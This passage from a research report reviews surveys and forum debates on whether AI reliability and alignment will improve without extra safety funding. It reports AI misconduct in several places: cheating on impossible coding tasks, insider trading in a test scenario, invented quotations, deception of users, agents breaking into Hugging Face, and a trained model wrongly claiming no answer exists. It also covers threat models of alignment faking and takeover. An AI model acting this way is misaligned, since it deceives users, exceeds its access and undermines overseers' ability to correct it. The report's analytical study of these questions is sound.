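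The AI Impacts surveys have a much larger and better-documented sample. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15 percent replied. The respondents broadly agreed that research to reduce the risks of AI should have a higher priority. AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024 but had not published the results as of October 2025.

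A common objection to these surveys is that people worried about AI are more likely to answer them. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. It also separately analysed respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample. This check concerns the risk questions, but it also gives some reassurance about the answers on safety research, which worried respondents would probably favour.

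However, respondents can say that safety research should have a higher priority without weighing any tradeoff, because the question doesn't specify an amount or what other research would lose money. Someone could agree and still put *d* at 0.9 for most faults if they thought the remaining 10 percent was badly underfunded.

### Why faith in scaling can go with support for safety research

It would be natural to assume that the people with the most faith in scaling see the least need for safety research. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found something close to the opposite. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical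 research than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings for the statements that bear most on funding:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
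| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Only 27 percent of all respondents agreed that existing paradigms could produce AGI, but safety researchers leaned towards agreement. Because they believe in scaling more than other researchers do, they worry that dangerous systems could arrive soon. They doubt that safety will improve along with capability.

Scepticism about scaling may also weaken the case for safety research. Respondents who doubted that existing methods could produce AGI were more likely to think it too distant to worry about (a correlation of −0.31 between the two answers). Those who thought it too distant were also more likely to call safety work a waste of time (a correlation of 0.30). Both correlations are modest and don't show that one belief causes another. But even if most researchers doubt scaling, a funder can't conclude that most want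 more money for oversight.

The statement about turning AIs off is also a solvability belief, since it implies that people already have an easy remedy for bad behaviour. About 35 percent agreed with it, compared with 15 percent of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Learning about the field may make the remedy less convincing, or people who already distrusted it may be more likely to read about the field.

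Field counts only ten safety researchers in the sample, most of them from one Cambridge fellowship. Every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. With so few answers, chance alone would typically move an average by 0.4 or 0.5. The gap of 1.17 between them and the academics on the first statement is larger than that, but it may reflect the views of one fellowship more than those of safety researchers in general.

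Industry respondents disagreed most strongly that safety work wastes time, although they were also the most likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Perhaps they were thinking of safety work that makes products usable. There were only 18 of them. Field also didn't ask who should pay for safety work, so their answer doesn't show whether they wanted outside funding for it. Surveys and interviews with software developers give a better view of what people in industry expect.

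In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed a larger group of about 125 alignment researchers for AE Studio, a company that does alignment research. They recruited almost all of them through a post on LessWrong, so the survey has no response rate. Respondents generally disagreed that "alignment research is on track to solve alignment" and doubted that existing research covered the range of plausible approaches. Berg and colleagues take this as support for neglected approaches, which is the kind of work AE Studio does.

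Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. They were less enthusiastic about using AI to do the alignment research, the approach that someone who expects future AI to fix the problem would favour. Theoretical work, which included systems whose designers can prove them safe, ranked last. Proof-based verification was therefore unpopular even among people who thought the field was off track. They may have thought it wouldn't work, which the budget model represents as a low chance of success, *s*.

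Like Michael and colleagues, Berg and colleagues asked respondents to predict their peers' views. Alignment researchers accurately predicted the popularity of research directions but misjudged when their colleagues expected AGI. Most did not expect it within five years, yet they thought most of the community did. This could distort research funding, because a researcher who thinks reviewers expect AGI within five years may not propose a seven-year project. This is a misperceived consensus in the strict sense, but it is about when AGI will arrive, not whether problems will solve themselves.

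### Surveys that asked where money should go

In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues came closest to asking about budgets. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security research, and 53 rated at least one of the 105 areas. Respondents rated an area's importance by whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated its tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the area's two average ratings, each out of 5, to score its promise.

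Oversight and monitoring of agents built on language models ranked fourth. Nine people rated it, with averages of 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, for a score of 19.70. The top-ranked area, with a score of 21.25, was research on how abilities emerge as models grow and how performance on particular tasks changes with scale. This research would help identify which faults scaling will fix. But only three people rated its importance, and all gave it 5. If one of them had given it 4, it would have scored 19.83 and ranked third.

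All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues call this a strong signal for funders. The signal is weaker than that, because they mostly invited researchers who had written notable papers in each area and encouraged people to rate only areas they knew. Researchers who have spent years on a topic rarely think that it is unimportant or that money wouldn't help.

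Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. Some were in security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain for AI systems, and others involved understanding in depth how models reason. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these areas need larger programmes lasting more than two years. A funder with $10 million might reasonably decide not to fund them, even if nobody else would solve them.

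The promise score resembles the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework without neglectedness. It also has no term for *d*. A respondent who expected companies to solve agent monitoring by 2027 could still rate it 5 for importance, because the question was about what would happen if someone solved the problem, not who would solve it. The word "extra" in the tractability question might lead a careful respondent to subtract what companies would do anyway, but the question included no instruction to do so.

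In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in work on catastrophic risks, answered a survey about priorities at the margin. The organisers published the answers of the 59 who consented. On a scale from −2 for much less to +2 for much more, the average was +0.78 for work on preventing people from using AI to seize power and −0.14 for work on preventing misaligned AI from taking over. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

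The 58 people who answered a further question could choose up to three fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 percent chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14 options. If everyone had chosen three options at random, about 21 percent would have chosen it. Respondents most often chose advocacy and policy.

This result could come from a belief that technical problems will solve themselves, or from a belief that technical research already has enough money. In memos written for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that the field lacked talented people more than funding, which would also make respondents less eager to spend on research. They disagreed about whether getting AI to do alignment research was a workable strategy or only a hope.

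One respondent did argue for moving resources because they expected a problem to be handled by default. They thought that, of the risks in the survey, AI-enabled bioterrorism was the one national security agencies were most likely to handle in the near term. They concluded that the community should spend less on it relative to the risk of authoritarian rule, which was more likely to come from those agencies. This is a qualitative version of the 1 − *d* discount, although it relies on government action rather than better models. The respondent made the argument in a survey comment and did not link it to a budget.

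The summit survey is also hard to interpret. Some respondents may have taken "more resources" to mean growth for the whole field, and others to mean a larger share of a fixed sum. Critics objected that the guest list favoured one circle within AI safety, and that the organisers had recommended memos arguing for the priority that ranked first. The organisers replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos.

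Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) also asked about marginal spending in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*. In July 2026, they ran 15 polls for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), an organisation that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings. One poll asked whether work on preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale was more important at the margin than work on preventing human extinction and similar catastrophes. They explained in a note that the question was about where the next dollar should go, not which subject mattered more overall. This is the right distinction for a funder, and few of the other surveys made it.

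CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports 1,444 public votes, about 96 per poll, and separate answers from a panel of 14 researchers. On a scale from −5 to +5, the public voters leaned against giving the next dollar to work on vast suffering (−1.2), while the panel leaned in favour (+1.2). A commenter pointed out that about half the panel worked mainly on animals, digital minds or suffering, which could easily explain the difference.

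The question in another poll was whether deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from the tools researchers use to inspect a model's internal workings. CaML reports that 84 percent of public voters agreed, but it states the claim more strongly, that such AIs will evade the tools. The panel was nearly neutral, at +0.4, and one member thought that evasion would be a problem only if developers trained models under strong pressure to hide. A funder could take the public vote as a reason to drop research on these tools because it will fail, or as a reason to pay for better ones, and the poll had no question about which to do.

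Loose wording affected most of the polls. One commenter said his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how he defined the terms. He recommended making each question precise enough for a forecasting site.

### The missing link to budgets

None of these surveys compared respondents' beliefs with their spending. An anonymous form could ask whether someone controls a grant budget, but the published results don't separate grantmakers from everyone else. Even at the summit, where some guests may well have had money to allocate, respondents said what the community as a whole should fund. People's survey answers can also differ from what they do. Michael and colleagues noticed something like this when 82 percent of NLP researchers said insights from neighbouring fields should get higher priority, even though little of that work was happening. They suggested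 that few people knew how to do it well.

The surveys also don't ask how likely a fault is to be fixed without more safety spending, which is the estimate most needed for the budget model. A useful question would specify a fault, such as agents deleting data without permission, along with a measurable standard and a date. Respondents would estimate the probability that AI systems will meet the standard by then with no additional safety spending, and the probability if funders add $10 million. The first estimate gives *d*, and the difference between the two shows how much the respondent expects the money to achieve. O'Brien and colleagues asked about the effect of extra money but not about what would happen without it.

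To find out whether the answers affect funding, a researcher could ask grantmakers these questions every year and compare their replies with the itemised grants they later approve. If a grantmaker's *d* for agent monitoring rose from 0.3 to 0.7 and grants for it then fell while other safety grants held steady, that would be much better evidence than any opinion poll. It still wouldn't be proof, because a new model could change both the grantmaker's belief and the quality of the proposals. Few people control large AI safety budgets, so the sample would be small, and their grants might identify them even if they answered anonymously.

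## Surveys and interviews with working engineers

Engineers who build and deploy AI systems are often the first to see their faults, and their employers probably pay for most of the work that makes those systems reliable. The belief that AI progress will fix reliability could reduce that work even if no grantmaker holds it. A team that expects the next model to stop making up figures may not write a test for the problem, and that decision won't appear in any funding record.

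### Where engineers' beliefs come from

Engineers form their opinions mostly from their own experience. For *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* (2016), Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird emailed a survey to about 2,500 software staff at Microsoft, and 564 replied. Respondents rated 16 claims, mostly about what makes code more or less likely to contain bugs, then ranked the influences behind the two opinions they held most strongly. Personal experience usually came first, followed by colleagues, then managers and mentors, then trade magazines. Research papers came fifth, ahead only of "other".

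Respondents agreed most strongly that code review improves quality, which many studies support. They were most sceptical of the claim that fixing bugs is riskier than adding features, although Devanbu and colleagues considered the evidence for it strong.

Devanbu and colleagues also checked one disputed belief against project data. Two large Microsoft projects, an operating system and a web service, each had around 8,000 developers in dozens of cities, so staff on both could judge from experience whether geographically scattered teams write worse code. The operating system staff tended to think they do, and the web service staff tended to disagree. The researchers counted the bug fixes in each project's roughly 400,000 files, allowing for each file's size, how often it changed and how many people worked on it. Distance had almost no effect on the number of fixes in either project, so the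 web service staff were right.

In an earlier Microsoft study they cite, software components written largely by teams spread across different buildings had 15 percent more defects, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of developers. Someone working on those components could easily have noticed the defects and wrongly blamed the distance. An engineer judging AI progress faces a similar difficulty. A team that switches to a new model may see fewer mistakes partly because it has also rewritten its instructions, added checks and learned which tasks to avoid.

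Software engineering researcher Tim Menzies and his colleagues have tested more of these beliefs. Shrikanth and Menzies (2019), in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction*, found that a belief held by 76 percent of practitioners had weaker support in project records than two others held by 30 and 57 percent. *Assessing Developer Beliefs* (2019) reports a similar mismatch across 46 projects, with the least supported belief among the more popular half. In *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020), Shrikanth and colleagues tested five textbook beliefs against records of 5,424 tasks, covering 1,356 developers between 1995 and 2006. They found clear support for only one, that quality brings productivity. Even if surveys showed that most engineers expect AI progress to fix reliability, their agreement would be weak evidence that it will.

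But engineers have some good reasons to expect help from the next model. In *What Survives the Next Model?*, Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) took 35 papers from a leading software engineering conference, each presenting a tool built around a language model. They gave the same tasks to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, using a single automatically written prompt and without letting it use tools or try again. The newer model beat the original tool in between 37 and 63 percent of the papers.

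Their opening example is AutoVerus, a system of agents that helps prove that Rust programs are correct. On a benchmark released two months after AutoVerus was published, it solved 20 percent of the problems, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 81 percent with one simple prompt. Researchers who had spent a year building such a system might reasonably wish they had waited for a better model.

These results concern average performance on tasks with known answers, and Salsabil and colleagues excluded papers whose tasks needed very large inputs or manual assessment. They also found tools that should become more useful as models improve, such as those that combine a model with symbolic methods or give it better information about the problem. They advise researchers to work on such tools rather than on workarounds for temporary weaknesses. Verification tools of this kind fit the case in the budget model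 where AI progress raises the value of research.

### Why companies left machine learning undefended

Studies of machine learning security from 2020 to 2023 show how companies handled their models' vulnerability to adversarial attacks, a fault that researchers had documented well but that had rarely harmed the companies. These attacks alter a model's inputs or training data to make it fail, or query it to extract private information. The systems studied were mostly classifiers and forecasting tools, not agents.

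Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. All 28 called the security of AI systems important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools and only three said they secured their machine learning systems. Most of the organisations worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government, and none was a startup, so the average company was probably doing less.

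One security analyst said that phishing and malware were more pressing, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Another respondent's organisation rented its models from a cloud provider and said it would "expect them to provide these robust algorithms and platforms". This is close to believing that the problem will be solved by default, although the respondent may have meant that providers ought to solve it, not that they would. Many analysts also assumed that popular machine learning libraries were already secure against such attacks because large companies had released them. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between expectations and reality.

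In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) looked for the reasons in more detail by interviewing 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through a freelancing site. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial attacks, and only one had built a defence. Some said their projects left no time to build one. One estimated that the necessary specialists would cost millions of dollars a year, and another said a bank would not accept a defence that made its model less accurate. In many teams nobody was responsible for the problem, and engineers often assumed it belonged to the security department. Several hoped to find a ready-made defence in a software library or cloud service, but none knew of one.

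The best statistical evidence that beliefs affect a company's precautions comes from *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey that asked 139 practitioners which of seven kinds of safeguard their organisations had. The number of safeguards depended on whether respondents had seen an AI system circumvented, how likely they thought an attack was in the next year, and how long the organisation had used machine learning. The organisation's size made no significant difference.

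A written fail-safe plan counted as much as a far more expensive safeguard, so the results don't measure spending. The relationship could also run the other way, if installing safeguards teaches people about the risks. The belief was about the chance of an attack, not the chance that someone else would fix the weakness.

Low spending may also have been sensible, since only five of the 139 respondents described an incident that Grosse and colleagues classed as an attack on machine learning itself. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners worried little because outsiders had little access to their models. Low spending is harder to justify on those grounds for an agent that reads emails and web pages written by strangers.

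### How teams check AI agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents that companies had deployed or were piloting. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected survey answers about 86 of these agents. Reliability was the biggest development challenge. When asked for their top priority, 38 percent of respondents chose core technical performance, a category that includes reliability, and 17 percent chose compliance.

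Most teams dealt with unreliability by limiting what the agent could do. In 68 percent of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One company's agent could read its production systems and write bug reports but could not change anything. Of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74 percent had people check the output, and 52 percent used another language model as a judge, often alongside human review. These measures work with today's models and don't depend on better ones. Pan and colleagues think human review could remain a deliberate part of the design even after models improve.

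Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of test tasks with expected answers) and relied on user feedback, expert opinion and comparisons between versions in live use. Some had good reasons, since in regulated fields there was little public data, and building a test set could take months of expert work. Mistakes by an AI agent handling insurance might become visible only when a patient's approval was delayed or money was lost.

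In the interviews, expected progress also changed what engineers worked on. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without training them further. Teams said that further training took a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. This is close to Cherny's argument against scaffolding, though the teams were avoiding a way of customising models, not giving up on checking them. New models also brought problems. One team kept an old model running because its agent depended on that model's behaviour and an upgrade could break the agent.

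The sample leaves out agents that never became reliable enough for a pilot, and Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their professional networks. The figures are therefore better evidence of how successful teams work than of how common each practice is. Models have also improved considerably since 2025, so some teams may now allow their agents more freedom.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, surveyed 27 AI product companies linked to a startup accelerator in December 2025 and January 2026. Seven companies had high confidence that a new version was better after they changed a model or prompt, 17 had low confidence and two had none. The question did not apply to the remaining company. The answer options linked low confidence to a lack of reliable evaluation, so these companies may have believed that models were improving but been unable to tell whether their own product was.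 That makes their experience a poor basis for predicting what the next model will fix.

The product around a model can affect results as much as the model does. In Lu and colleagues' own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 in Claude Code but 53 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A company that changed its model and product at the same time could easily credit the wrong one for a change in results.

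### Trust now and expectations for later

Surveys of developers have covered trust in AI much more often than expectations about it. The programming site Stack Overflow received more than 49,000 responses to its 2025 survey. The share of developers who distrusted the accuracy of AI output rose from 31 percent in 2024 to 46 percent, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). The share who trusted it fell from 43 percent to 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Yet 84 percent used AI tools or planned to, up from 76 percent.

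A smaller survey found a similar result among developers who use Solidity, a programming language for blockchain software. In 2025, 88 percent of them used AI tools at least monthly and 45 percent distrusted the output. Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, wrote that developers treat AI like a "fast, fallible collaborator" and verify its output themselves. Waters also noted that Stack Overflow recruited respondents mainly through its own channels, which favours its most engaged users.

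Developers' trust in the tools fell while models were improving, perhaps because they gave the tools harder work or saw more mistakes as they used them more. Trust depends on the job a tool is given as well as on the tool itself, so it need not follow the model's average performance.

Trust in current AI tools also differs from the belief that later models will fix reliability. A developer may distrust today's output and still expect next year's model to get it right. Cherny's advice that founders look for what the current model does badly depends on this combination. Another developer may trust today's tools for simple work but doubt that they will ever manage anything harder. The two attitudes can also have opposite effects on spending, because distrust is a reason to pay for checks now, while expecting a fix is a reason not to build checks meant to last for years.

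The newer studies of people who build or use agents also focus on the present. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports how 80 people who build software engineering agents rated statements about their challenges and working practices. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) covers how software practitioners respond when an agent asks for permission to act. The research group METR did ask developers for a forecast, but it was about how much AI would speed up their own work. None of these surveys reports engineers' estimates of how likely a particular fault is to disappear without extra work.

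### What companies spend

The studies of companies contain figures on staff and working practices but almost none on money. In Lu and colleagues' survey, five of the 27 companies had dedicated testers, 19 relied on developers to test as a side task, and three waited for users to complain. This is little investment in testing, given that 16 of the companies reported unstable or inconsistent output, the most common technical problem in the survey.

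A belief that better models will fix the problem could explain the low spending, but so could the ordinary pressures on a startup. Mink and colleagues' interviewees had no time, money or clear responsibility for defending their models, and Pan and colleagues' teams found good tests expensive to build. These pressures would keep spending low even at a company that didn't expect better models to fix the problem. Interviewees may also not mention a belief that everyone around them takes for granted, so its absence from their answers doesn't rule it out.

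Companies can also spend heavily on reliability without funding much research. Paying a doctor or engineer to review an agent's output all day is expensive, but the review protects only that company's users. The few benchmarks that Pan and colleagues found were each so specific to one business that other companies could not easily reuse them. Funders therefore can't assume that companies spending on reliability are paying for general methods of verification or oversight.

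Company accounts also would not show whether developers stopped testing an agent because they expected a better model. When developers test between other tasks, the cost is included in their salaries, so the accounts would look the same if they stopped. To detect the change, a researcher would need to know how the developers spent their time before and after they began to expect a better model.

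## Forum arguments that safety will come by default

Surveys seldom record why people expect AI's faults to disappear. The reasons are easier to find on forums such as LessWrong, where people who work on AI safety have argued since late 2025 over whether alignment will happen by default. Broadly, this means that companies will end up with AI systems that pursue the goals people intend, without a research breakthrough. This goes beyond reliability, because a model that pursues the intended goals can still make mistakes. But much oversight research is meant to catch models that pursue other goals, and it would be less valuable if such models were unlikely to appear.

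The argument has four premises:

1. Current models mostly follow their training.
2. Methods for training and checking models have improved along with the models' capabilities.
3. Companies need dependable products, so they will keep fixing faults.
4. Better models will help people solve whatever problems remain.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has worked at the safety organisations Redwood Research and FAR.AI, made most of this case in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), saying he was "fairly convinced" of it. He described current models as nice but somewhat naive. In his view, heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results, had made them better at following their developers' intentions. In one of his examples, from the safety lab Apollo Research, a model playing a stock trader traded on inside information under pressure from colleagues. Garriga-Alonso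 thought the model had inferred that its managers wanted this. In the results he quoted, the rate of this behaviour fell to nearly 0 percent when instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100 percent when they strongly encouraged it.

To show that methods were improving, he cited an experiment by Cundy and Gleave. They built a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity and used it to train a model to be honest. Lies fell from 25 to 5 percent, and the detector kept working without updates. His evidence on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, was weaker. FAR.AI had found that larger models weren't consistently harder to jailbreak unless developers gave them explicit safety training, although they learned more efficiently from that training. This is evidence that scale helps when combined with paid safety work, but not that it helps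 on its own.

Garriga-Alonso expected each generation of aligned models to help supervise the next. Other proponents emphasise commercial pressure more than he did, arguing that any company selling a model has to test and monitor it anyway. In *AI Alignment is the Default*, Decker similarly expects people to test AI systems and patch particular problems, as they have with other technologies.

### What "default" includes

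In the budget model, a default solution is one that needs no extra safety funding. Forum participants often assume more spending than that. One commenter on Garriga-Alonso's essay put the chance of alignment by default at about 40 percent, but took "default" to mean that hundreds of very smart people work day and night on existing techniques. Another agreed that the field was ahead of expectations, but put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at more than 5 percent even if a tenth of all AI investment went to safety.

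Garriga-Alonso also assumed that some people would keep working on alignment. In a reply to a critic at Anthropic, he credited the company with much of the progress and said it should continue while the rest of the field did something else. He wrote that things would be in terrible shape if everyone quit. His argument is mainly a reason for outside funders to leave, and it depends on companies continuing to pay for alignment work. A grantmaker who read only the essay's title could easily miss that condition.

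### Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple change their minds

Garriga-Alonso had once been much more worried, writing on the Future of Life Institute's page *Adrià Garriga Alonso* that humanity would probably lose control of its future after a few generations of AI-driven AI development if alignment methods stayed the same. By December 2025 he had left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

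*Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, his profile at the research training programme MATS, describes alignment as solved for models in the current paradigm. It still proposes safety work, both on future models and on technology that helps rival groups cooperate, such as ways to verify what a data centre is computing. His belief seems to have redirected his own work, but whether it also redirected any funding is unknown.

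In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British government research funder ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency), lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, Transformer reported. He based the new figure on the assumption of no further progress on alignment, so it is close to an upper limit on his 1 − *d* for extinction. If the old figure was based on the same assumption, and alignment competes for money with a problem that has equal stakes and a *d* of 0.2, the change would cut alignment's share in the budget model from about 36 percent to under 8 percent.

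However, few problems have stakes as high as extinction, and Dalrymple told Vals in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* that the remaining risk was "unacceptable and worthy of more effort to reduce". The first remedy he listed was better tools for building formally verified software and hardware, which was also the direction he was taking his ARIA programme. A person can therefore become much more optimistic about alignment and still favour verification research.

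After 2016, game-playing systems that had learned without human guidance persuaded Dalrymple that AI could become strategically powerful without any moral sense. He now thinks the most efficient route to powerful AI involves learning nearly all human concepts, including what it means to be good, as he explains in his *Dialogue* with Gabriel Alfour. He said that talking to language models had restored his confidence in this idea. Question-and-answer benchmarks could not capture it, he said, but a person with more than a thousand hours' experience could get a good sense of a new model in about two. Personal impressions like these give a funder very little to check. Alfour objected that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt, and that people tend to draw out answers that resemble their own thinking. Dalrymple conceded that models still often try to deceive their users,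 though he thought developers' harsh instructions to them did not help.

### Replies to the four premises

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, accepts that most current models are "pretty well aligned". Others think this is too generous. A commenter on Garriga-Alonso's essay had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a PDF. It invented some, then invented more when the commenter insisted on real ones. When Garriga-Alonso tried the same file, the model found genuine quotations elsewhere on the web but didn't mention that it couldn't read the document. He thought the original case looked like a reliability problem, while the commenter called it lying because the invented quotations were exactly what a user would hope to see. Another participant suggested that the distinction matters because hallucination should fade as models become more capable, but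 deliberate deception may get worse.

Coding agents provide stronger evidence against the idea that safety will come by default. One commenter cited Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 percent of the time, even when the prompt asked it to say if a task was impossible. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Two months later, a commenter wrote that Garriga-Alonso's essay "has not aged well". Readers had earlier criticised a footnote defending insider trading, and Garriga-Alonso had added a note calling it "naive, perhaps like the rest of the post".

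Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, gives the most detailed reply to the claim that methods are keeping up. Current methods work, he argues, because people can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. Once models do things too complex for people to understand, developers lose that source of truth and can't tell whether a correction worked. He also updates three warnings from early 2024 about how training could produce a dangerously misaligned model:

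| Possible cause | Hubinger's 2024 estimate of a catastrophic problem | His view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character the model learned from text | 10–15% | Seen, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world | 20–25% | Hardly encountered yet |

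The last of these worries Hubinger most. If a company trains an AI to run a business for months and rewards it for profit, the training favours acquiring resources and influence. A model that develops long-term goals of its own could behave well during training to stop developers from changing those goals, and rewards based on results would then no longer correct them. His argument is strong against anyone who treats the success of current methods as proof that they will keep working. But it concerns a kind of training that developers had barely begun, so it can't show how likely the failure is, and his percentages are personal judgements.

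Garriga-Alonso answers that developers will have time to learn. Transformer quotes him as writing that alignment is easier than people expected "because we can fail at it many times and still be OK". His reason is that no single new model will suddenly become powerful enough to dominate the world. Simon Lermen, who debated him in *Will we get alignment by default?*, thinks there may be only one chance, because if a model succeeds in taking over, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, partly agrees with both. He says researchers can improve their safeguards step by step, but are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman.

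The commercial premise has weaker support. Even Garriga-Alonso lists harm from economic incentives among the problems to work on next. One of his commenters pointed out that a truly moral AI would refuse to fill the internet with junk, so companies have reason to build something else. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that safe AI is possible but that companies won't achieve it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He has written that political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7 percent. If he is right, extra funding would make a considerable difference,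 even though some methods have worked better than he expected.

Hubinger supports the plan to use AI for alignment research, but gives four reasons not to wait for it. People will probably still have to do much of the work when the hard problems arise. Somebody must first align the AI that does the research, which may require solving some of those same problems. People who haven't worked on the problems won't know what to ask the AI for or how to judge its results. And companies racing each other may not leave enough time for the research at the end.

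Other optimists still see a need for safety research. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* argues for hope partly on the grounds that the first AI systems to transform the economy may be "really dumb" in many ways, and therefore usable as assistants before anyone builds something more dangerous. Its author said in the comments that this made research on supervising and using such systems look important, not that alignment would be solved by default. *How hard a problem is alignment?* gives a lower estimate of risk but guesses that the field is only 10 to 20 percent of the way to a solution, and calls for more than doubling the field's growth rate.

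### Whether evidence from current models carries over

People who agree that a current model behaves well can still disagree about what that implies for much stronger AI. Garriga-Alonso asked why models would suddenly start thinking about taking over if their written reasoning has never shown them seriously considering it. A commenter replied that, by the same logic, AI would never gain any ability it currently lacks. For example, models at the time rarely asked people for help when it would have been useful, but few would conclude that a much more intelligent system never will.

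How much the evidence should change someone's mind also depends on what they expected beforehand. *genericmodel's Shortform* argues that people who worried about alignment three years ago already expected training on human feedback to work for quite a while, so its continued success is only a small reason for optimism. A reply to Hubinger in the discussion of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* counters that today's models have taught researchers something about the hard part of alignment, because they show that intelligence need not look like ruthless optimisation. Someone who expected any very capable AI to be ruthless should have changed their mind. But neither argument establishes what would happen under a different kind of training.

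*Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* argues that language models get much of their niceness from imitating people, but that a model that keeps discovering new knowledge without human examples will need some other standard of success. The more it learns from that standard, the less it will imitate people, until it single-mindedly maximises whatever its developers chose to measure. The essay also criticises the pessimists, arguing that current models are obedient in some situations and defiant or strange in others, which makes serious misalignment in future possible but not certain. Developers also have obvious improvements left to make, such as correcting training tasks that accidentally reward cheating.

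For a funder, this disagreement is partly about which *d* to estimate. Someone could reasonably estimate 0.9 for language models trained roughly as they are today and 0.2 for systems that learn mostly by trial and error. A funder who used a single figure for "alignment" would miss this difference and most of the case for research on the second kind of system.

### How engineers argue about hallucination

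On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, people argue about the narrower question of whether language models will stop inventing facts. In a 2026 discussion of hallucination rates, one participant thought the problem looked easy to fix. Developers could give a model thousands of attempts at a question and, if none succeeded, train it to answer that it doesn't know. Another explained that companies had not done this because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. A model with a 10 percent chance of being right on each of 100 questions would average ten points by guessing and none by saying it doesn't know.

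A third participant had tried something similar with close to a million examples, some of which paired a question with search results that did not contain the answer. After training, the model began to respond that no answer was available when one was, even for simple arithmetic. One person's experiment is weak evidence about what a large company could achieve, as its author partly accepted, but it illustrates how fixing one fault can create another.

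They also disagreed about what counted as improvement. One common measure, the hallucination rate, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. A model that gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 30, has a hallucination rate of 40 percent. Another that gets 20 right and 20 wrong, and declines 60, has a rate of 25 percent, although it gave just as many wrong answers and far fewer right ones. In a separate thread, a sceptic complained that neural networks quickly reach high scores on any measure that people define, so progress on convenient measures shows less than it seems to.

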